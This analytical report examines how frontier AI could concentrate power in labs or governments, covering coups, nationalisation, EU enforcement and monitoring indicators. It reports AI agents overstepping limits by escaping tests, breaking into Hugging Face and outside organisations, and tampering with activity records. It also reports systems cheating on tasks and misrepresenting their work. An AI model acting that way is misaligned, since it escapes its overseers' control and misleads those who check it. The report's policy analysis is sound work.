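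A lab that hides its best models also gives up revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a second feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more computing power and data, which may relieve the shortages that would otherwise stop the first loop. A lab that sells nothing new would have to fund its research some other way. Anthropic has large computing bills and could not hold back new models for long without very patient investors.

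Automation would free a lab's leaders from another constraint, their staff. In 2023 OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. If AI systems did most of the research, the same threat would have little effect, whether the staff wanted to restore an executive or stop a dangerous project.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to whole countries. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. The paper warns about AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable models. Both heads of state and lab executives could exploit these weaknesses. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that coups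 almost never happen in mature democracies, and that people who take over one institution still have many others outside their control.

The lab's leaders would also need to control their own models, which they can't take for granted. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving roughly 1,200 AI agents that it had set to complete hacking tests separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. If a lab's research depended on systems like these, its executives might lose control along with everyone else.

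### Would a small lead grow?

Suppose two projects start at 1.0 and 1.1. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays 10% ahead. If each project's growth rate instead rises in proportion to its size, a project that starts at x reaches x/(1 − xt) at time t, and the gap widens:

| Time | Project starting at 1.0 | Project starting at 1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
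| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

However, the leader never gets further ahead in time. The follower reaches each level 0.09 time units later, which is about 33 days if one unit is a year. When the leader has 110, the follower has only 10, but 33 days later the follower has 110 too. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those days to stop the follower, perhaps by sabotaging it or getting a government to shut it down. If growth levelled off, the follower would catch up.

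The formula also breaks down at t = 0.91, when the leader would become infinitely capable. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than such formulas suggest. Designing, training and testing each new system takes time, and growth can head towards infinity by a fixed date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

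If both projects in the example follow the same growth rule but can improve themselves only ten times per unit of time, they reach 4.3 and 6.1 at t = 0.9, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 11. The ratio still grows, reaching three by t = 1.2. Ord also expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the formula to national economies and finds it incomplete. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought considers the spread of technology the more serious obstacle, because customers can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay for, and rivals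 can take apart chips and robots to copy them. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop that spread.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would become rarer once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. This is plausible for trade secrets but doesn't apply to products on sale. *Decisive Economic Advantage* adds that a rival can match a model without matching its economic benefits. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, but that doesn't show China would gain as much from AI as the United States.

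### How much AI research can AI do?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because different sources measure different things. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its own work, which show that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Also according to Anthropic, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

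AI systems have a mixed record on two other parts of research, finding new ideas and working out why experiments fail. AI systems working on their own have beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem, according to Chan and colleagues. But GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Current systems also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people still have to check it.

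*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why such weaknesses matter for the growing-lead argument. A standard model of automated research implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible and separates the range of tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. A lab could run millions of copies of an AI model and might still miss an idea that a few good researchers would find.

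Progress is clearer in the length of the tasks AI can finish. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. But good benchmark scores don't always lead to faster work in practice. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far have been too small to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that point.

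Other developers still catch up quickly. In a May 2026 analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. They are probably further behind the models that labs use internally. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for fifteen weeks before the company put a model from the same line on general sale. Adding those weeks to the four months gives a total delay of more than seven months.

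A four-month delay is reassuring only at the present pace of AI progress. If progress became ten times faster, the leader would make 40 months' worth of today's progress in those four months. Followers would also be using AI to catch up, so the delay might shrink, but no one has evidence yet on which effect would be larger.

### The state absorbs the labs

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Officials decide that AI is too important to leave to companies | A crisis, or a foreign rival close behind |
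| The state takes charge through contracts, classification or a central project | Legal power or the labs' consent, and researchers who stay |
| Only a small group can see and direct the work | Legislators and judges who accept the secrecy |
| The group stops needing money or help from outside | AI that earns revenue and can replace officials and soldiers |
| Elections and courts can no longer remove the group | Security forces that obey it over the law |

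The US government took some early steps in this direction in 2026. It used export controls to shut down two models, classified the threshold for its reviews, and reportedly considered security clearances for sensitive cryptography research. But officials had little influence over how labs trained their models, and they withdrew the June order once it had served its purpose.

A president who wanted to take over the labs outright would probably need Congress to authorize it. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills to prevent a strike, because no law allowed it. A president could avoid this problem by gaining control through contracts, if the labs consented. A lab short of money or afraid of foreign spies might welcome the state as a customer and protector.

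Some people would support centralising AI for good reasons. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a sole developer would face less pressure to neglect safety, and that fewer people could misuse a dangerous model if only one project had it. But it warns that a struggle over who runs the project could make everyone take more risks on the way to centralisation. Measures short of centralisation can also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed limit on automated research could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

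In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, with Chinese competitors only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a classified council of officials and lab executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with another lab, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. Although the government has formally absorbed Apex, the company holds the real authority because officials rely on its models to understand the world.

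The Manhattan Project was secret and centralised, as a frontier AI project might be, but Congress took control of atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima. It could do so because the public had learned about the bomb and the project depended on public money. An AI project might keep its best results secret for longer and could pay for itself by selling weaker models. On the other hand, AI labs have customers, unlike the Manhattan Project, and those customers would notice a takeover immediately.

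### When a state no longer needs its citizens

A government that replaced its workers and soldiers with AI would be harder to remove, and it might reach that point without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because of explicit mechanisms such as elections, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, fight, run offices and obey most laws voluntarily. Following the historian Charles Tilly, the paper argues that these needs helped push governments to educate their people and give them political rights.

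AI could weaken each of these needs. If AI systems produced most of a country's income, the state could live on taxes from the companies that owned them. Automated police and armies would not refuse an order to fire on protesters. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a state that kept people in these jobs might fall behind one that replaced them with AI. In one possible outcome they describe, people still vote and formally hold sovereignty, but politicians rely on AI to decide which laws to pass, write them and explain what they mean.

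The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can become less dependent on public consent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after people. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi Arabia is better described as a state that provides for its citizens without letting them choose who governs.

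Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money therefore seems to do less damage where strong institutions already exist. Retired people also have a lot of political influence in most democracies, even though they no longer work or fight, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that pensioners' votes count only because the state still depends on the rest of the population to uphold elections. No state has yet stopped depending on its population in this way, so that answer is untested.

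The process is also at an early stage, if it has begun. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US national income had stayed at around 60% for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including theirs, for assuming that AI advances without interruption while it erodes the economic and political systems around it. Frontier AI needs working power grids, chip factories and capital markets, so a society whose economic and political systems were failing might no longer be able to build it.

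### Labs and agencies come to depend on each other

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Agencies rely on labs' models for their most important work | Models far better than the alternatives |
| Labs rely on agencies for contracts, protection from spies and permission to release | Officials who can grant or withhold these informally |
| Each shields the other from scrutiny | Secrecy, and a shared interest in avoiding blame |
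| Outside checks lapse | Legislators who let them expire, or overseers who get all their information from the agencies and labs |
| Nobody can afford to end the arrangement | No rival supplier, and too few people who can do the work without AI |

Control could become concentrated in a few hands for good through ordinary incentives, without anyone seizing power or nationalising anything. Michael Glennon describes a network of security officials that arose in the same way. An agency that depends on a lab's model has a reason not to publicise the model's faults, and a lab that wants a quick review has a reason not to complain about the agency.

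Some early steps toward concentrated control have already happened. The military relied heavily on Claude to choose targets in Iran, and the NSA helps decide how the government reviews new models. Leading labs reportedly paused cryptography research at the government's request, without a public order. None of this shows that outside checks have lapsed, since journalists reported the pause and Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the review framework.

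The Department of War's break with Anthropic is good evidence against the last step. The department could largely replace Claude within months because OpenAI and others had comparable models to sell. It would have found a dispute with all the leading labs at once much harder to win.

Customers have fewer alternatives among suppliers of chips and computing power than among AI labs. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. An agency that changes labs may therefore still depend on the same few suppliers.

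Overseers could also come to depend on labs' models. For example, congressional staff might use a lab's model to summarise the agency's reports about that lab. 80,000 Hours worries that AI advisers could favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody checked how training had shaped their advice. Staff could reduce this risk by comparing models from rival companies, but that would help less if the models had similar biases.

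Mutual dependence requires less new technology than an intelligence explosion, so it is probably the most likely of the three routes. It is also the easiest to reverse while agencies can still change suppliers and Congress can demand records. It would become permanent only if they lost those options, perhaps because one lab had pulled far ahead of the others.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society about as much as electricity did, but over decades. Researchers have to invent a method, then companies have to build useful products from it, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan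 and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because of laws and caution.

They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. A very capable model has only the access and authority that people give it. They doubt that AI will become much better than trained people at predicting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a lab with a large technical lead would have no reliable way to outmanoeuvre a government.

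This objection is strongest against the final steps of each route. Replacing an army or a civil service requires procurement, testing and retraining, which give opponents time to notice and object. Even Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to allow for such delays by raising their estimate of the research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade from 1,000 to 10,000 times the starting level. They still expect AI to supply far more than that. Their answer depends on whether extra thinking can make up for slow experiments, and that may differ a lot between mathematics and medicine.

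The objection that adoption is slow applies less to the early steps of a lab's own route to control. A lab can automate its research without waiting for hospitals or armies to change how they work. Anthropic's reported shift to AI-written code took less than a year and a half. Slow adoption elsewhere might even make the problem worse, because a lab using its best models every day could pull further ahead of a legislature still deciding whether to buy older ones.

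Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice is also relevant to central projects. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers to make it safe, because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those developers' security. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving its defences against hacking. This advice is still reasonably sound even if they are wrong about the speed of AI progress, although a very fast acceleration would leave little time to build the defences.

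### Would competition keep control spread out?

Competition among labs is the most concrete reason to doubt that any of them will get far ahead of the others. In 2026 OpenAI matched the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within months, Google DeepMind is also at the frontier, and Chinese developers publish strong models that anyone can copy. Each of these companies would lose a great deal if another gained lasting dominance. So would most of the people who now hold power, including senators, judges, generals and foreign leaders, and they would probably resist.

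People might refuse to join even a winning coalition if they foresaw that some of its members could later exclude them. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. The argument is weaker when a single government is in charge, because the government can stop its own members from splitting off.

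However, competition among a few labs still leaves control with a few people, and it can push them towards steps that make concentration more likely. A lab that fears falling behind has more reason to automate its research quickly and keep the results to itself, and a government that fears a foreign rival has more reason to centralise. Competition also ends if the labs merge or the state takes them over.

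Rivals and legislators can respond to a lab's lead only if they know about it. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover labs' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what labs should measure. Some labs publish figures voluntarily, but the coverage is patchy, so a lab could be months ahead of its rivals before anyone outside it knew.

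## How do China, Europe and countries without frontier labs compare?

A government's power over frontier AI depends heavily on where the labs are. China's leaders can instruct Chinese labs. The European Union can set conditions for selling models in its large market, though the leading labs are American. Britain has skilled testers but relies on labs to consent to testing, and most other countries can do little except choose a supplier.

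### Does the party control China's labs?

In China, the question is how much control the Communist Party has over AI companies, because the party doesn't face competitive elections. The National People's Congress passes laws, but voters can't use it to remove the party from power. Even if the party gained complete control over the country's labs, Chinese citizens would have no more say over them than before.

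The party and the state have several ways to direct a company:

- Companies must register public models. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator.
- Party members inside a company form their own organisation. The party's constitution requires one wherever there are at least three members, which gives the party a channel for instructions and information.
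- State funds buy shares. In 2021 one bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.
- The state supplies and buys computing power. Officials have pushed state-owned companies to build more of it, and the current five-year plan includes government purchases of computing services.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to seize a lab because it has so many other tools. Even in a crisis, the article expects tighter licensing, deeper party involvement and compulsory government access to come before any seizure. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, also thinks the party is in command, since it sets long-term strategy and directs companies towards its goals.

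Companies still lead on the technology. They need elite engineers, commercial customers and room to experiment, and a nationalised lab could fall behind if its best researchers left. So Chinese officials, much like the legislature in Aghion and Tirole's model, can overrule a lab but probably know less than it does about the options. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so registration reveals little about internal deployment. Chinese labs have also published the weights of several of their strongest models, and Beijing could not recall those weights later.

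Links with the military are harder to assess. Segal describes a decade-long policy of "military-civil fusion", meant to get technologies like AI to the armed forces faster. Yet The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI labs have been deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. This is fairly weak evidence that Chinese labs avoid military work, because outsiders see less of Chinese military procurement than of American, and an army can download a published model without signing a contract with its developer.

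### What can the European Commission demand?

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, stronger formal powers over frontier models than any American agency has. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

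The Commission acts through its AI Office. A Chinese business journalist, 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the main powers by article:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require changes, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |
| 101 | Fine a company |

The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

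Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission's access to a model can include the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the lab's own employees can reach. American testers working under Executive Order 14409 get only what a lab agrees to give them. Commission officials can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. In an urgent case, they can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the company broke the law, before they open formal proceedings.

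The AI Office is short of staff to use these powers. It began enforcement with 36 staff in its evaluation unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had a contract with any model developer in the previous year. This sensibly guards against conflicts of interest, but it could count against some of the best evaluators, because labs hire them too.

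### How has the Commission used its powers?

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release.

A harder case concerns AI agents that broke out of tests. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had voluntarily handed over some documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient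 and sent formal requests. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss such incidents.

These events show how much the Commission still depends on companies to tell it what has happened. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Earlier, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit the report the law required.

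### Does the AI Act reach inside American labs?

The Commission says the duties of advanced developers apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Lawyers are less sure, because the AI Act regulates products and most of its duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats the question as open and sets out arguments on both sides.

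The case against coverage is that the act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as models built solely for scientific research. Its preamble adds that the duties should not apply to a developer's purely internal use of its own model if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

The case for coverage relies on how labs use their models. A lab usually builds an internal model into a larger system, with tools and access to the company's computers. If it puts that system into service, the model inside it counts as on the market under the act's preamble. The act also covers AI systems run outside the EU when people use the output inside it. An American lab might therefore come under the act by sending the results of an internal research system to its staff in Dublin.

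A model that writes code for products sold in Europe seems most likely to be covered, and one that researchers use only in California seems least likely. A court would have to settle the cases in between, and none has.

The Commission has more practical influence over a lab that wants to sell the model in Europe eventually. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, which asks developers to describe how they have used a model to develop or oversee other models. But a lab may use the model for some time before it files that description. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that labs' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

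An order to withdraw a model from the EU also would not stop a lab from using it in America. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had shut down the offending model and moved to another. The Commission can control what Europeans buy much more easily than what American labs develop.

### What can Britain's testers do?

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and looks for ways around their safeguards. Christakis notes in *The Anthropic episode* that, according to Anthropic, the institute helped test the safeguards on Fable 5 before its launch. But no British law requires a lab to hand over an unreleased model, so the institute can test one only if the lab agrees. It can test models with public weights without permission.

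Testing in July 2026 suggests that public bodies can have real expertise. The institute and the US Commerce Department's testers measured the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the two bodies published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing its weights. One test was an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

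The testers called the assessment preliminary. The simulated network was weakly defended, and the model's overall score rested on one set of 41 tasks. But the assessment gave the public a measure of Kimi K3 that didn't come from its developer, and the testers found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Another public body, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had reported in March that, for about £65 an attempt, the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack, up from almost none eighteen months earlier.

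However, the institute had no power to delay the release of Kimi K3 or its weights. Britain has therefore developed the ability to learn about frontier models, but it cannot make decisions about them or stop them. Parliament could change this by requiring labs to provide access to a model before selling it in Britain. Britain also has some direct influence over Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company.

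### When another government withdraws a model

Countries without frontier labs can lose access to a model through a decision they have no part in. In June 2026, the US order against Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in allied countries as well as in America. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes the complaint of Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister: "British hospitals were piloting it. Not any more." France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

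Christakis argues convincingly that the order wasn't an American "kill switch" aimed at Europe, although some European politicians called it one. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans, and then used export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available. But the US government didn't consult its allies. Britain's testers had helped examine Fable 5, yet British ministers had no formal say in whether British hospitals could keep using it.

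If the French parliament voted to guarantee French hospitals continued access to an American model, the vote would bind the hospitals and perhaps the developer's French subsidiary, but not the US Commerce Department. French voters can't remove the department's officials or the developer's directors. Segal points out that labs themselves could also cut off a country during a dispute over tax or regulation.

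Few countries have a nearby alternative to American or Chinese AI. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a combined share of about 90% for the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. They add that all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products rely, come from those two countries.

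### Can other countries build a replacement?

A national frontier model would offer the most independence, but few countries could afford to keep one up to date, because the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and developed its own Falcon models. But it still depends on American chips, and to get them it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

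Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a determined government can build something like last year's model. That may be good enough for translating documents or sorting security alerts, but less so for defending a power grid against attackers who have newer models.

Countries can share the cost of computing. The EU plans four or five large sites with about 100,000 AI chips each. Five sites would have about 500,000, fewer than the roughly 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski report at xAI's Colossus 2 data centre. The EU would still import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. Governments sharing the sites would also have to agree on who uses them first in a crisis.

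European countries jointly paid for their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States had once deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. But a navigation system stays useful for many years, while a frontier model can fall behind within months, so Galileo is a better argument for shared data centres than for a single European model.

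Open weights are cheaper and available now. Once a government has downloaded a model and can run it on its own computers, no foreign official can switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough computing power for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The main drawback is that open models have been weaker. The July assessment compared Kimi K3's hacking skills with those of the best closed models:

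| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code they chose on a target, out of 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap. Both sides have also released stronger models since July. But the comparison suggests that a country relying on open models would have had a usable but weaker fallback that summer.

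Open models also leave a country dependent on someone else for the next version. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their best models, and in July US officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models. A government that wants a reliable fallback should therefore keep its own copies and the computers to run them. However, attackers can use the same models and remove their safeguards with further training.

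For most countries, combining stored copies of open models, some domestic computing and a few expert testers looks more realistic than building a national frontier lab. Negotiated guarantees of access would also help, though a government acting quickly might ignore them. American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives Washington a reason not to cut off foreign customers often, but this didn't prevent the June order.

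A few countries have more to bargain with. The United States and China both rely on other countries for important parts of the chip industry, particularly the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips and the Taiwanese factories that make them. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return for continued supplies. But both depend on American military protection, so they would find it hard to threaten to withhold those supplies.

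## Which indicators would show control shifting, and what do they show now?

As of December 2026, the indicators are mixed. In June, US officials got two models off the market within hours, but they did so without a law Congress had written for that purpose. Companies' average transparency score has fallen, partly because the questions became harder. The number of legislators who can see the government's classified tests may matter more than any other indicator, but it isn't public.

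### What makes an indicator useful?

A good indicator is something outsiders can observe and date, is hard to manipulate, and has an earlier figure for comparison. At least one possible result must also count against the claim being tested. Someone who treats a secret review of a model as proof that agencies are taking over, and a public review as proof that they no longer bother to hide it, will see either kind of review as confirmation.

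The number of labs with published safety frameworks is an easy indicator to manipulate, and it misses cases where labs weaken their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), five of the nine companies it assessed had published or updated fuller frameworks, but four of those five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold.

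Chin and colleagues list bias, lack of detail and lag among the reasons sensing fails. Lag is a particular problem for frontier AI because labs may release several new models before an annual score comes out.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a response, because no single advance in AI has dramatically changed policy. Its indicators concern AI capabilities, but the caution applies even more to indicators of political control, where one new case can change a percentage greatly.

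### Twelve indicators

The table groups twelve indicators by the five abilities that control requires. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) provides the transparency score, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides the comparison of open and closed models. "Unmeasured" means that an indicator has no reliable public figure.

| Ability | Indicator | Data source | Latest reading | Since 2024 | What would reverse it |
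|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know | Days from a model's first wide internal use to its disclosure | Labs' documents | 42, for Mythos Preview | No baseline | Every leading lab discloses within days |
| Know | Share of new frontier models that a public body tests, with published results | Testing bodies | Unmeasured | Unknown | A full public list of tests and results |
| Know | Legislators and staff cleared to see classified tests | Congress | Unmeasured | Unknown | Regular access for the relevant committees |
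| Know | Average transparency score out of 100 | Stanford CRFM | 41 in 2025 | Down from 58 | A higher score on the same questions |
| Decide | Share of release limits that rest on statute | Public announcements | 1 of 6, disputed | No earlier count | Congress passes a law and officials use it |
| Stop | Time from a government order to a model's withdrawal | Company statements | Hours, in June 2026 | First case | A lab refuses or stalls |
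| Stop | Share of a lab's research that AI leads | Labs' reports | 26% at Anthropic, in August | Up from 1% in March 2026 | People take back more of the work |
| Reverse | Share of contested orders that a court reviews before they lapse | Court records | 3 of 4 | First cases | Officials drop more orders before judges rule |
| Reverse | Months by which open models trail closed ones | Mozilla | About 4 | Probably shrinking | The gap widens |
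| Replace | Time the government needs to replace a lab as its supplier | Press reports | About 7 months | First case | Only one lab can do the work |
| Replace | Staff moves between labs and agencies | Job announcements | Unmeasured | Unknown | A public count shows few moves |
| Replace | Largest company's share of AI chip sales | Stead and Hobbs | 83% (Nvidia) | No comparable figure | Several suppliers of similar size |

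Outsiders need two dates from the lab to calculate the disclosure delay, and Anthropic published both for Mythos Preview. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced it was holding back another model and limiting its own staff's use of it. Telling the public about a model before its release is an improvement, but the delay can't be calculated without the date when staff first used it. A lab that publishes no dates should get the worst score on this indicator, because otherwise honest labs would look worse than secretive ones.

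Outsiders can count the test results that public bodies publish, but not the tests that stay secret. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's director for both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for trusted partners. Outsiders would know more under this proposal, but officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

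Congress could publish the number of cleared legislators and staff without revealing anything about the tests. For comparison, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had 18 members and about 20 staff. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that legislators were criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI in August 2026. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that some also demanded action to find out what had happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. These complaints suggest that many members weren't well briefed, but they are weak evidence, because legislators also complain about things they understand well.

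The four contested orders in the table are President Trump's instruction that agencies stop using Claude, the two supply-chain labels, and the June export order. Judges reviewed the first three, which concerned what the government and its contractors could buy from a lab. No court reviewed the export order, the only one that concerned what a lab could offer the public, and the Commerce Department withdrew it after 18 days. Officials can keep this score high by making requests instead of giving orders.

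The Department of War took about seven months to replace Claude, but that may not predict how long the next replacement would take. On 5 June a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). This gives officials more bargaining power over each lab but may leave them with fewer suppliers. A better indicator would be the largest lab's share of all government AI work, which outsiders can't calculate because some of the work is classified.

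Staff moves between government and AI labs are hard to interpret even when they are public. Paul Christiano, for example, was an AI adviser to the US government before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. People like him can bring a public body's concerns into a lab, and a lab's former staff can teach an agency what to look for. But officials who hope to work for a lab later may treat it leniently. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, staff moves can inform the principal but also change what she wants. A count of moves can't separate these effects, so an indicator would also need to record what each person did before and after.

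### How many limits on releases rest on statute?

Public information is enough to calculate the share of limits that rest on statute, though the result depends on some legal judgments. A limit here is any 2026 decision that withheld, delayed, narrowed or withdrew general access to a particular model made by a US frontier lab. The definition excludes the supply-chain labels, which restricted purchases, and the reported pause in cryptography work, which restricted research.

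| Date | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general sale | Company decision |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter citing export law |
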